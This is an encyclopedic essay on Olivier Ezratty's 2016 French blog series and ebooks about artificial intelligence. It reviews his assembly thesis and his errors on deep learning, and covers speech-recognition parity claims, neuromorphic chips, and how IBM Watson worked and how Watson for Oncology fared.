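# Olivier Ezratty's 2016 blog series on the advances of artificial intelligence

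## The nine articles and the ebooks that followed

*Les avancées de l'intelligence artificielle* ("Advances in artificial intelligence") is a series of nine long articles in French that the technology consultant Olivier Ezratty published on his blog, Opinions Libres, between 6 March and 10 May 2016. It surveys the history and methods of artificial intelligence (AI), the chips that run it, the companies that sell it and the jobs it might take over. A week after the last article, Ezratty collected the series in a free ebook, and four much longer ebooks followed.

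Part 1 came out three days before AlphaGo, the Go-playing program of Google's subsidiary DeepMind, began its match against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. In *Les usages de l’intelligence artificielle 2019*, Ezratty (2019) called the 2016 text "V0", a first rough pass at the subject just as the media wave around AI was starting.

### The author and his method

Ezratty graduated as a software engineer from the École Centrale Paris in 1985 and joined Microsoft France in 1990. According to his online biography, he became marketing director there in 1998 and head of the developer division in 2001. He left in 2005, according to *Olivier Ezratty*, a profile by Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme he works with. By 2016 he was advising companies on innovation, business plans and marketing, with a focus on television, cinema and photography. He also published long, free reports, including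 a 394-page guide to start-ups in 2016.

In *Les avancées de l'intelligence artificielle*, Ezratty (2016) wrote, "I am not a specialist in this field," and added that he was learning as he went and sharing the results. He relied mostly on wide reading. He published the work in parts, partly so that readcould send comments and suggestions between articles. By part 4, AI specialists had told him in the comments that the field was still at the craft stage, mostly a matter of tinkering, and he took up the point. French start-ups also wrote in, and he added many of them to part 6.

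This is a reasonable way to learn a subject in two months, but a list that grows when companies volunteer themselves is not a representative sample of the industry. For the American start-ups, Ezratty relied "shamelessly", in his own word, on a market map by the firm VentureScanner. He also admitted that most start-ups documented their technology too poorly for him to judge whether they had advanced the state of the art.

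| Part | Date in 2016 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 March | Terms and key questions |
| 2 | 13 March | History and techniques of AI |
| 3 | 16 March | IBM Watson, the system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and the marketing of AI |
| 4 | 28 March | American AI start-ups |
| 5 | 11 April | AI start-ups bought by large technology companies |
| 6 | 17 April | French AI research and start-ups |
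| 7 | 24 April | Modelling and copying the brain |
| 8 | 2 May | Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, and what it means for AI |
| 9 | 10 May | The automation of occupations |

These are dates of first publication, and Ezratty kept editing the articles afterwards. Part 5, dated 11 April, refers to a deal of June 2016, and part 6, dated 17 April, mentions Google's purchase of the image-recognition start-up Moodstocks in July 2016. A sentence in the surviving versions is therefore weak evidence of what he knew on the date at the foot of the article. He also missed an inconsistency. Part 1 says the founders of AI conceived the field in 1956, while the start of part 2 puts its beginning in 1957, "as we saw in the first part".

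### Five questions and the assembly thesis

In part 1 Ezratty set himself five questions:

1. What are the main technological components of AI?
2. What do people use AI for?
3. How do companies sell it, taking IBM Watson as the example?
4. How is the industry developing, from Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM down to the start-ups, where does France stand, and what part does open-source software play?
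5. How do the components improve: through new techniques, through better hardware or through both, and in what proportion? What could speed this up or slow it down?

He promised to follow this order and broadly did. Part 2 covers the components, part 3 Watson, parts 4 to 6 the industry, and parts 7 and 8 the prospects for further progress. Uses have no article of their own and are discussed throughout the series, mostly in the descriptions of companies. The longest article, according to Ezratty, is about jobs, which are not among the five questions.

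Ezratty's main thesis is that people wrongly talk about AI as a unified whole. He wrote that news coverage encourages readers to group together Watson, Boston Dynamics' walking robots and Google's self-driving cars. He described AI as a variety of solutions, and said that it "is not a product" or a single program like a word processor or an operating system. Each solution relies on dozens of different components. Some capture sound and images, others interpret information or process language, and others draw on large databases. Combining them was still "bricolage" (do-it-yourself tinkering), in a field that he thought had not left its stone age after some fifty years.

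Integration may therefore be the hardest part of the work. Ezratty expected much of the sector's growth to come from what he called integrative AI, the combination of several techniques in one solution. His example was speech recognition, where developers paired statistical methods with neural networks, programs of simple connected units that learn from examples. A reader, Aymeric Poulain Maybant, had sent him a 2005 doctoral thesis on such hybrids in cognitive science.

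In part 4 Ezratty suggested a way to check whether AI is a craft. If it is, AI companies should earn their revenue largely from services tailored to each client, and the smaller the share of finished product in a company's business, the closer it is to craft work. He conceded that public data do not include this share, so an outsider would have to be a client, an investor or a job candidate, or read the employees' LinkedIn profiles. In part 5 he used the same idea to dispute the popular belief that Google had bought up all the AI worth having, arguing that buying a few luxury glassworks does not make someone the only person who knows how to make glass.

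He also drew comfort from the thesis. The variety of AI systems, he wrote, gives "for now" a kind of protection against the dangers that Stephen Hawking and other "Cassandras" had warned of. This step is much shakier than the description it starts from. That companies in 2016 assembled their products from odds and ends is a fact about those products. Whether somebody could later build one system that does many of the jobs at once is a separate question, and "for now" leaves it open. (Large language models, single networks that translate, write code and hold a conversation, have since strained the description as well.)

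### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Ezratty defined AI as the sciences and technologies for imitating, extending or augmenting human intelligence with machines. He then separated "strong" AI, which would imitate the human brain and be conscious, from "weak" AI, which develops step by step from more elementary tools. He also presented a three-level scale and linked to a 2015 essay on the blog Wait But Why that had popularized it.

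Artificial narrow intelligence, or narrow AI, is the lowest level and handles problems in one defined domain. This was the state of the art in 2016. Ezratty's examples include IBM's 1997 chess computer Deep Blue, search engines, bank-fraud detection, assisted driving, Apple's Siri and Google Translate. He left out problems that simple algorithms can solve, so he did not count aircraft autopilots as AI.

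Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is intelligence as capable and versatile as a person's. Ezratty wrote that it requires language, the senses, associative memory, judgement, learning from books and from experience, forming concepts, inventing things and coping with the unexpected. He thought one could add feeling emotions, sensing other people's, having desires and controlling one's impulses. This is a demanding standard, since a machine might do all of a person's intellectual work without wanting anything. He judged AGI still far off, though he saw some abilities in language and general reasoning beginning to emerge. He thought its arrival depended on better hardware and a better understanding of the brain.

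Superintelligence, which Ezratty called artificial super intelligence, exceeds people in every domain, including creativity and social skill. The "singularity" is the point at which machines overtake people, a word he took from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and from an essay by the philosopher David Chalmers. Ezratty argued that machines already outperformed people wherever memory mattered, so reaching superintelligence would mean surpassing them in the remaining domains rather than in all of them at once. Some optimists expected superintelligence to make discoveries that would make people immortal. He replied that medicine advances through experiments on living matter, which stay slow with or without AI.

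Ezratty reported that forecasts put AGI between 2030 and 2100, and superintelligence a few decades later. He didn't name the forecasters, and the range is wide enough to be hard to refute. He reasonably asked why the step from AGI to superintelligence should take decades if accelerating hardware drives the whole process.

### Where the classifications collide

Part 1 divides the field in at least half a dozen ways, most of them taken from other people's diagrams, and they are inconsistent with one another. The clearest conflict is in a passage on "symbolic" and "computational" intelligence. Ezratty wrote that symbolic intelligence solves problems with knowledge, and he called this the current domain of AI and machine learning. Computational intelligence, in his account, solves them with data from examples and learning. He placed neural networks in this second category, along with fuzzy logic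 (reasoning with degrees of truth) and genetic algorithms (which breed and select candidate solutions).

Ezratty put machine learning under the symbolic heading and neural networks under the opposite one. But machine learning means learning from examples, and neural networks are one of its main methods and the best known. The term "symbolic" usually describes expert systems, which apply rules that people have written. Just before this, Ezratty had given another scheme that gets the contrast right, in which symbolism deals with abstract thought and connectionism, the neural-network approach, deals with perception.

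Ezratty noted that one diagram listed data mining, machine learning and statistics as separate methods, even though data mining can use machine learning and machine learning can use statistics. He ended by writing, "Are you lost already? Me too!"

### From nine articles to 742 pages

The ebook followed on 17 May 2016. In *Les avancées de l’intelligence artificielle… en ebook*, Ezratty (2016) described small additions throughout and a new part on chatbots, programs that converse with their users.

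Ezratty (2017) gave the next version a new title, *Les usages de l'intelligence artificielle* ("The uses of artificial intelligence"), and a new aim. He wanted to get away from fantasies about the singularity and an "Armageddon" of employment, and to help companies use what already existed. He said the new edition let him correct a good number of technical errors and errors of judgement in the first, but he did not list them in the announcement. He kept the assembly thesis almost word for word, including its reference to the stone age.

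*Les usages de l'intelligence artificielle 2018* (Ezratty, 2018) was a fairly complete rewrite, with twice as much material on particular industries. In it, Ezratty described his "squirrel and hazelnuts" method of setting news items aside all year, then going through them when it was time to write and adding university courses, scientific papers, analysts' reports and start-up databases. That edition drew on more than 1,500 documents. The 2019 edition updated nearly every part, and the coverage of business uses again grew the most. In the last edition, *Les usages de l'intelligence artificielle 2021*, Ezratty (2021) added material on AI's energy consumption and its uses against Covid-19, and called the 2016 ebook a "prequel".

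| Date | Ebook | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2016 | *Les avancées de l’intelligence artificielle* | 158 |
| 19 October 2017 | *Les usages de l’intelligence artificielle* | 362 |
| 15 November 2018 | *Les usages*, 2018 edition | 522 |
| 18 November 2019 | *Les usages*, 2019 edition | 624 |
| 23 February 2021 | *Les usages*, 2021 edition | 742 |

There is little evidence of how the public received the articles and ebooks, and most of it comes from Ezratty. He counted more than 32,000 downloads of the 2017 edition; no such figure has turned up for the 2016 text. The website electronique-mixte.fr reposted the 2016 ebook as course material in 2018, although a corrected edition was already available. From November 2017 Ezratty taught a two-day course at Capgemini Institut, a training company, with a programme close to the contents of the ebook, and two sessions in late 2018 sold out. This suggests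 there was demand for a plain guide in French. It doesn't show whether specialists thought the guide was accurate, but by 2018 people from the field were checking his drafts, including the neural-network researcher Françoise Soulié Fogelman.

Ezratty's *English bio and background* dates his first ebook on quantum computing to September 2018, two months before that year's AI edition. He kept both going for a while, but the 2021 AI volume appears to be the last. Seven months after it, he switched the quantum book to English. *Understanding Quantum Technologies* (Ezratty, 2026) reports a new edition every September since the first. The 2026 edition has 1,822 pages.

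AI has become a side topic in his writing. In *Understanding Quantum Technologies 2025*, Ezratty (2025) mentions new material on quantum machine learning and thanks Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for help with the content and with moving the manuscript from Word to the typesetting system LaTeX. He recommends that readers daunted by the book's length use NotebookLM, Google's AI tool for querying documents, to ask questions about it.

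## Neural networks, deep learning and the chips to run them

Ezratty argued that AI is an assembly of separate techniques, and part 2 of the series catalogues them. It starts with the history of the field, then moves from simple methods up to speech recognition and software agents, with a long digression on computer chips. Part 8 returns to neural networks and covers how fast they are improving.

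### Two winters and a revival

Ezratty tells the history of AI largely as a history of bad forecasts. In 1958 the American pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years one computer would be world chess champion and another would prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, about thirty years late, and in 2016 Ezratty considered the theorem prediction still largely unfulfilled. AI systems have since proved such theorems, nearly six decades after the deadline. In Ezratty's account, Simon also predicted that machines would be capable of all human intellectual work by 1978, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that the problems of AI would be solved within a generation. Ezratty concluded that forecasters can be right about what will happen but badly wrong about when. He thought the people who expected machines to outsmart humans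 by 2030 were making the same mistake.

In 1973 the Lighthill report to Britain's Science Research Council questioned the value of research on robotics and language processing. Britain and the United States cut their AI budgets, and this first "winter" lasted until 1980. Expert systems then revived enthusiasm. Japan launched a billion-dollar "fifth generation" computer project, Britain launched the £350 million Alvey programme, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA started its own programme. All of them failed quietly, and a second winter began around 1990, partly because computers were too slow to process speech and images.

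Part 2 attributes the revival since the early 2000s to faster hardware, the internet, large amounts of data, demand from fields such as robotics and computer security, commercial applications, a more experimental style of research, and the victories of Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo. The victories brought publicity but don't explain why the methods had started to work. Researchers gave fewer reasons. In CNRS Le Journal's *Des machines enfin intelligentes ?*, the computer scientist Jérôme Lang says that people had known since the 1980s that neural networks worked, but lacked the computing power and data until the mid-2000s.

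Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, put the turning point later. In Part 2, Ezratty recommends LeCun's opening lecture at the Collège de France. In an essay included in the press pack for the course, Collège de France's *Le « Deep learning », une révolution en Intelligence artificielle* (2016), LeCun wrote that researchers had neglected neural networks from 1997 to 2012. Then graphics processors capable of a trillion operations a second fell below €1,000, experiments at Microsoft, Google and IBM halved speech-recognition errors, and a team from Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In *La revanche des neurones*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) quote a French vision researcher who remembered an error rate of about 27% for the best rival systems and 17% for the Toronto team's. Ezratty does not mention this contest in Part 2, though he does mention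 a much less influential Japanese network from 2006.

### From brute force to agents

The simplest method in the catalogue is brute force. A chess program tries possible continuations and prunes unpromising branches. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. This method works only when the machine can handle the number of combinations, so it suited chess better than Go.

Rule engines reason from statements such as "if X and Y are true, then Z is true". An expert system combines a rule engine with a knowledge base, most of which people enter by hand, and can trace each answer back to that knowledge. Ezratty blames the decline of these systems in the 1990s on the difficulty of getting knowledge out of experts. Statistical methods estimate the chance of an event, such as a fraudulent card payment, from past events. Fuzzy logic had few uses, such as Volkswagen gearboxes and traffic lights.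 Support vector machines learn from labelled examples where to draw the boundary between categories. Ezratty places speech, image and video recognition above all these methods, with agents at the top, because they draw on the simpler methods.

This is still a good introduction for newcomers, but it misjudges the relative importance of the methods. Ezratty wrote in March 2016 that the most widely used ones were mathematical and procedural, while neural networks were making headway. A month earlier, LeCun had written in the Collège de France essay that every smartphone speech recogniser had used deep learning for several years, and that most teams in speech and vision had switched to neural networks almost overnight. LeCun was promoting his own life's work, and Ezratty may have been right about business software as a whole, but Ezratty's view was out of date for the fields where AI was advancing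 fastest.

### How a network learns

A neural network mostly multiplies and adds. Each unit, or artificial neuron, multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple function, such as a threshold, before passing the result on. Learning means changing the weights so that the output moves closer to the right answer.

In this example, one unit has a single input and no threshold. The input is 2, the weight is 0.5 and the target, or right answer, is 3.

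1. The unit outputs 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is 2 too low.
2. The loss, a measure of how wrong the output is, is half the squared error: ½ × (1 − 3)² = 2.
3. The gradient tells how the loss changes as the weight changes. Here it is the error times the input, (1 − 3) × 2 = −4. The minus sign means that a higher weight gives a lower loss.
4. The learning rate, 0.1, sets the size of the step. The new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.9.
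5. The unit now outputs 1.8, and the loss falls to ½ × (1.8 − 3)² = 0.72.

A second step takes the weight to 1.14 and the loss to about 0.26. Each step removes 40% of the remaining error, so the weight approaches 1.5, where the output is exactly 3. With a learning rate above 0.5, each step in this example overshoots so far that the loss grows.

The perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's artificial neuron of 1957, outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised it because a single perceptron can't learn "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two zeros must give 0, so the threshold can't be negative. Each input alone must give 1, so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the two weights together also exceed it, and the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are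 1. Ezratty thought the book delayed AI research considerably.

A second layer of neurons solves the problem if it can be trained. An early weight affects the output only through later weights, so back-propagation starts from the error at the output and works backwards, multiplying by the later weights and the slope of each neuron's function to find the gradient for each earlier weight. Ezratty dates the method to the 1960s and its rise to about 1986. According to LeCun, when such a network is trained on images, the first layers detect edges and later layers combine them into patterns, then parts, then objects.

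### What the series got wrong about deep learning

Part 1 put machine learning and neural networks under opposite headings. Part 2 goes too far the other way by treating neural networks as the basis of machine learning in general. Yet Ezratty had just described support vector machines, a learning method that competes with neural networks. Decision trees, another common method, also do not use neurons.

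Ezratty defines deep learning too narrowly, as layers of "restricted Boltzmann machines" that feed one another. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a network with one visible and one hidden layer, connected only to each other, that learns without labels to generate data like its training examples. Stacking them had been an important step. Part 2 cites the 2006 paper in which Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh used them to train deep networks one layer at a time. By 2016, though, this was one of several methods and no longer the main one. In the Collège de France essay, LeCun defined deep learning as a series of trainable modules in successive layers, all adjusted together by back-propagation. He did not mention Boltzmann machines, and the network that won ImageNet in 2012 contained none.

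Ezratty also wrote that deep learning could in theory teach itself without a training database. Boltzmann machines can learn without labels, but they still need data. LeCun said that the learning then in use was "purely supervised", with people supplying the right answers, and that his field had yet to work out how machines could learn without them. Ezratty admitted that he found AI harder to grasp than genomics and that he got lost on the fifth page of a free deep learning textbook.

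In part 8 Ezratty called neural networks old and their progress "slow in principle", and said better hardware now allowed up to 14 layers. That number was out of date, since part 2 reports a 22-layer network in Google's FaceNet, which recognised faces with 99.63% accuracy, and Microsoft researchers had published ResNet, an image-recognition network with 152 layers, in December 2015.

ResNet is also evidence against the claim of slow progress, because its depth came from a new design as well as from faster chips. Its shortcut connections add a block's input directly to the block's output. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) explain in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* that such shortcuts avoid a problem that had made very deep networks hard to train.

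Ezratty's view has some merit, since "old" was a fair description of neural networks in 2016, though "slow" was not. The researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed said that when someone asked LeCun in 2012 whether the winning models differed from those of the 1980s, he answered that they were exactly the same. But a year after the series, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a design in which each word of a text can draw directly on the others, and today's large language models grew out of it.

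### The speech forecast

Speech recognition is easier to test because part 2 gives numbers. Microsoft's assistant Cortana got about 8% of words wrong, which Ezratty put at twice the human rate. AI's error rate was falling by 25% a year, and Microsoft expected to match people within a few years. At that pace, the error rate would fall from 8% to the human rate of 4% in ln 2 ÷ ln(1/0.75), or about 2.4 years, by the summer of 2018.

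Microsoft announced parity with professional transcribers in October 2016, seven months after part 2. Its research system had an error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard, a standard set of telephone conversations between strangers, and the professionals did no better.

The machine had improved, but the standard of comparison had also shifted. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced the usual human error rate of 4% to a source that gave only a "personal communication" as evidence. They measured the rate themselves by adding the test recordings to a transcription firm's weekly workload without comment. The transcribers got 5.9% of words wrong on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, a set of more casual calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's system would still have been well behind the old figure of 4%.

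Saon and colleagues at IBM doubted the new estimate of the human error rate in transcribing speech. They had three transcribers work independently and a fourth check the results. Their best transcriber made far fewer mistakes on CallHome than the estimate suggested.

| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system (revised paper, February 2017) | 5.8% | 11.0% |
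| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system (March 2017) | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Saon and colleagues called parity on CallHome "a distant dream". They also noted that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training data, which makes the test easier for a machine good at memorising voices. In August 2017 Microsoft reached 5.1% on Switchboard, matching IBM's transcriber. A fall of 25% a year from 8% would have given about 5.3% by then. The trend Ezratty reported was therefore sound, though a figure for Cortana and a research system's score on Switchboard may not measure the same thing.

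Ezratty's reservations about speech recognition have held up better than the headline claim of human parity. He warned that speech recognisers lacked the context of a conversation, struggled with noise and did worse in languages such as Chinese. In its 2017 announcement, Microsoft likewise listed noisy rooms, distant microphones, accents and languages with little training data as unsolved problems.

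Several of these problems remain in 2026. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested eleven current systems on dictated English, most of it from a single speaker. Error rates ranged from 3.9% to 13.6% in a quiet room, but from 4.2% to 46.6% when the speaker whispered. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026), a test of recent open models on fourteen English accents, found large gaps between the best- and worst-recognised accents, even in models that performed well on average.

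### TrueNorth against the graphics processor

Microsoft's speech system depended on graphics processors, or GPUs. Xiong and colleagues found that a GPU ran their acoustic networks 10 to 100 times faster than an ordinary processor, and training on many GPUs at once took one to three weeks instead of months. Ezratty knew that Nvidia's GPUs could run neural networks, but he expected more from neuromorphic chips, whose circuits are laid out as artificial neurons and synapses.

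Minsky and Dean Edmonds built a machine that simulated 40 neurons with 3,000 vacuum tubes as early as 1950, by Ezratty's dating. Ezratty's ideal chip would have a vast number of tiny processing units with their own memory and as many connections as possible. One candidate component was the memristor, whose electrical resistance changes under a voltage and then stays at its new value. A memristor can both store a weight and multiply an input by it, because the current is the product of the voltage, which represents the input, and the conductance, which represents the weight. Leon Chua conceived the device in 1971 and HP produced one in 2008, but HP shelved its plans with the memory maker Hynix in 2012. Ezratty mentions a high reject rate in manufacturing and a limited number of write cycles.

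TrueNorth, which IBM presented in 2014, used conventional transistors and simulated one million neurons and 256 million synapses on 70 milliwatts. Nvidia's PX2 board for cars drew more than 200 watts and needed water cooling. Ezratty judged that GPUs, which only simulate neural networks, were "probably" less suitable than real artificial neurons and synapses.

The difference in power is nearly 3,000 to one, but the devices did different jobs. TrueNorth could only run trained networks, so developers trained them beforehand on other hardware, usually GPUs. The chip was also far from IBM's goal of a computer with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses running on one kilowatt. Ten thousand TrueNorth chips would supply the neurons and use about 700 watts, but supplying the synapses would take some 390,000 chips and 27 kilowatts.

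Ezratty seems to have assumed that hardware closer to the brain must suit neural networks better. LeCun said that neural networks relate to the brain as aeroplanes do to birds. Neural networks require a huge number of simultaneous multiplications and additions, as do video game graphics. In part 8, Ezratty worried that each neuron in a hardware network could connect only to its neighbours. GPUs don't have this limit because they store connections as numbers in memory.

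In 2026, large AI models are still trained and run mainly on GPUs, most of them Nvidia's, and on chips such as Google's TPUs, which do the same kind of arithmetic. Neuromorphic chips remain mostly a research technology. Intel's Hala Point, delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons, but the leading models do not rely on such systems. Ezratty's broader forecast in part 8, that specialised processors were a promising route, was more accurate. His example was Nvidia.

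### A chain of agents or a single model

Agents are at the top of the catalogue. They are programs or machines that take in information, decide what to do and act. Ezratty describes a chain of them in which one turns speech into text, the next works out the meaning, another searches a database and the last words the reply. A spoken translator similarly uses separate agents for recognition, translation and speech. Combining agents in this way is integrative AI, and in part 8 Ezratty suggests that it might even solve general problems. He also imagines hybrid hardware that combines optical, quantum and graphene processors with ordinary silicon.

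The best systems of 2016 support him. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. Microsoft's speech recogniser combined several kinds of neural network with older statistics on word sequences. Xiong and colleagues reported an error rate on Switchboard of 6.6% for the best single network and 5.8% for the full combination.

After that, the largest advances came instead from training one kind of network at a much greater scale. A large language model interprets a question and writes the answer, often without searching anything. Some models also take in sound and reply in speech, so one model can replace the whole chain. This helps because a transcript loses the tone of voice. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "I'm fine", which can express reassurance, sarcasm or distress. But in tests by the same researchers, who work for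 the voice company Hume AI, some speech-to-speech agents still relied largely on the words.

Developers still assemble components around a language model, connecting it to search engines, databases and programs that run code, but the model selects which tool to use and when. In Ezratty's chain, the developer fixed the order in advance. He regarded integration as a new and valuable human skill, and the model now does part of this work.

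Systems can still fail badly where one component passes its output to another. Dictation apps often run a small speech detector before the recogniser to filter out silence. When Mansoor and colleagues did this with OpenAI's speech model Whisper, the error rate on whispered English rose from 10.1% to 51.4%, because the detector classified much of the whispering as silence and removed it.

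## IBM Watson, the AI market and the future of jobs

Part 3 of the series moves from techniques to commercial products, with IBM's Watson as the main example. Watson fits the assembly thesis well because it was a large collection of separate programs that together beat two *Jeopardy!* champions. IBM then used the Watson name for a range of business products, and Ezratty admired the marketing more than the technology.

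### How Watson chose an answer

In *Jeopardy!*, the host reads a clue, and the first of three players to press the buzzer gets to answer. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score and a wrong one subtracts it, so players must judge within a few seconds whether they know the answer. In *Building Watson* (2010), Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues describe how their system, DeepQA, made this judgment.

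1. It parsed the clue and looked for the word that gives the type of answer, such as "country". It could also split a clue into parts. To name the northernmost of the four countries without diplomatic relations with the United States, it first had to find the four.
2. It searched its stored texts and databases and drew several hundred candidate answers from the results. For about 85% of questions the right answer was among the top 250. If the search missed the right answer, Watson could not recover it later.
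3. Quick tests cut the list to roughly 100.
4. For each remaining candidate it searched again, this time with the candidate added to the words of the clue, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the evidence.
5. It merged candidates that meant the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe".
6. A statistical model, which the team had trained on old questions with known answers, weighed all the scores, ranked the candidates and estimated the probability that the top one was right.

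The scorers had different strengths. One clue was about who received a presidential pardon on 8 September 1974, and Watson retrieved a passage about Ford pardoning Nixon on that date. A scorer that counts shared words rates Ford and Nixon about equally, while one that compares grammatical structure favours Nixon, the person pardoned. Another clue was about the country with which Chile shares its longest land border. Simple search scores favoured Bolivia because a border dispute had kept it in the news, but geographical and textual evidence put Argentina ahead. Watson could look up the answer directly in a database for fewer than 2% of clues.

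The probability mattered as much as the answer. On a $1,000 clue, a player who is right with probability *p* can expect to gain 1,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) = 1,000(2*p* − 1) dollars, which is a gain of $700 at 85% confidence and a loss of $200 at 40%. Staying silent is usually better below 50%, though the state of the game also affects the decision. In another illustration, from Ferrucci and colleagues, a system knows 40% of the answers. If it can tell perfectly which ones it knows, it can answer only the most promising half of the questions and get 80% of those right. Without that ability, it would still get only 40% right, however few it attempted.

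An early version of Watson took two hours to answer a question on a single processor. Running it on more than 2,500 processor cores cut this to between three and five seconds. Ezratty reported 750 servers, 16 terabytes of memory and 200 million pages of content, but the number of servers is wrong. IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* gives 90 servers with 2,880 cores, and a blog post hosted by IBM identifies them as "Power 750" machines, so Ezratty seems to have mistaken the model number for the number of servers.

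### Why Ezratty was less impressed than the press

Ezratty watched one of the televised episodes and a little-known game on YouTube in which Watson played against the journalist Miles O'Brien and David Gondek, one of Watson's developers. Watson missed a question asking for the Dallas square where Kennedy was shot and another about vermiphobia, the fear of worms. It trailed for the first half and finished with $31,999, against $28,000 for one of its opponents. Ezratty suspected that speech recognition had failed on the rarer words. He had also read somewhere that people typed in the questions, which could have introduced errors.

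Neither guess matches IBM's account. Gondek (2010), in *How Watson “sees,” “hears,” and “speaks” to play Jeopardy!*, explains that Watson could not hear and received each clue as electronic text as soon as the clue appeared on the board. It pressed a real buzzer with a mechanical thumb. The best human players could be faster because they anticipated the signal that opened the buzzers, while Watson could only react to it.

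Ezratty also thought that Watson worked offline for speed, and that this limited what it knew. According to the Computing Community Consortium (2011), an American computing research body, Watson was offline because the human contestants had no internet access either.

Ezratty wrote that he would have been amazed if Watson had tried to answer every question and crushed its rivals. He gave it too little credit on the second point. PBS (2011) gives the final score as $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter, so Watson won far more than the other two combined. But such totals depend heavily on a few large bets, and Ferrucci and colleagues had warned that one or two games would not be a statistically meaningful test. Their own tests on more than 2,000 unseen questions are better evidence. Watson got about 85% right when it answered only the 70% of questions for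 which its confidence was highest, while an older IBM system got 13% right when it answered all of them.

It is a mistake to expect Watson to answer every question in the game, since its ability to decide when not to answer was one of the hardest things the team had to build. But Ezratty made the good observation in the same passage that Watson did what Google's search engine should perhaps do one day. Google now puts written answers above its search results, although a language model writes them without DeepQA's scorers.

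### Watson for sale

By 2016 Watson was a set of online services for software developers. Ezratty listed four of them. The first converted documents into a form Watson could use, and the second sorted questions into categories. The third ran scripted conversations from decision trees, as shopping websites had done for years, and the fourth combined an open-source search engine with machine learning. Customers still had to write code, supply content, plan the dialogues in detail and integrate the result. A shopping assistant for the clothing brand The North Face struck him as heavily scripted.

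This was craft work of the kind Ezratty had described elsewhere in the series, and IBM had the consultants to do it. About 2,000 people worked on Watson, and he guessed that another 270,000 worked in IBM's services business. About 400 outside companies were building on Watson. IBM said it was investing more than $1 billion in "cognitive computing" and hoped that Watson would bring in $10 billion a year within about ten years, an amount Ezratty put at over 12% of IBM's revenue at the time.

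Ezratty found Watson hard to compare with its rivals because IBM did not explain in detail what it contained. The range seemed narrow to him, mostly conversational agents, with nothing for images or robots. The remark about images conflicts with part 5 of his series, which says that in 2015 IBM bought AlchemyAPI, a company that analysed images and recognised faces. The conflict illustrates his point, since even a careful outsider could not tell what the name Watson covered. IBM used it for both scripted dialogue tools and the machine that won *Jeopardy!*, which had little in common. The ten-year period for the $10 billion target has ended, but the target is difficult to check because IBM has not reported Watson's revenue separately.

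### Cancer care

IBM's showcase was Watson for Oncology, which it had developed with the insurer Anthem and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Ezratty wrote that it analysed patients' records and offered doctors a choice of treatments, each with a confidence score. More than fifteen hospitals and centres used it. He insisted that Watson assisted cancer specialists and did not replace them, and that it depended on other people's research, with each article representing three to seven years of work by several scientists. He also doubted that it could use the charts in those articles, which often contain the essential data.

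Ezratty largely repeated IBM's account of Watson. He described cancers as ideal diseases for Watson because they have many causes, and said Watson helped to optimise surgery, radiotherapy and chemotherapy. He cited no trial in which patients did better or independent doctors judged Watson's advice, but he did notice that IBM kept using the same few case studies.

Watson did poorly after 2016. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began building its own adviser with IBM in 2012. University of Texas auditors found that the project had cost more than $62 million. By the time their report became public in early 2017, the hospital had put the project on hold without using the adviser to treat patients. The auditors examined contracts and payments and gave no opinion on the software.

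In July 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations by Watson for Oncology. In one example, Watson suggested giving a severely bleeding patient a drug that can cause serious bleeding. Sloan Kettering said this was a hypothetical test case. According to the documents, the developers had trained the system on a small number of invented patients, with treatments chosen by Sloan Kettering's doctors. Ezratty had asked in 2016 where Watson's data came from. He answered that it came from published research and the results doctors entered, as IBM's marketing suggested.

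In 2022 IBM sold Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for a little over $1 billion. The sale included Truven Health Analytics, which had data on 200 million patients. Truven alone had cost IBM $2.6 billion, according to Ezratty. He had called buying data an original strategy because good data were scarcer than algorithms. That may well have been true, but IBM failed to turn the data into a product worth what it had paid.

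Ezratty (2019) was more reserved about the field as a whole. He mentioned surveys in which half of AI projects failed, but objected that they did not compare AI projects with ordinary software projects, which might fail as often. Well-documented case studies were still rare.

### What to ask a vendor

Part 3 ends with the start-ups. Ezratty compared the AI in their products to the real pieces of fruit in a yoghurt, except that nobody knows what fruit it is or where it came from. He suggested asking them:

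1. Does the software consist of existing open-source components or of the company's own?
2. Where do the data come from?
3. How much preparation do the data need before the system can use them?
4. Did the system take a lot of testing to develop, or does every new customer require it?

His example was Savvy, a Microsoft Excel add-on by the French company Yseop that described a chart in English or French sentences. The advertising presented it as a powerful AI engine that made data understandable to everyone.

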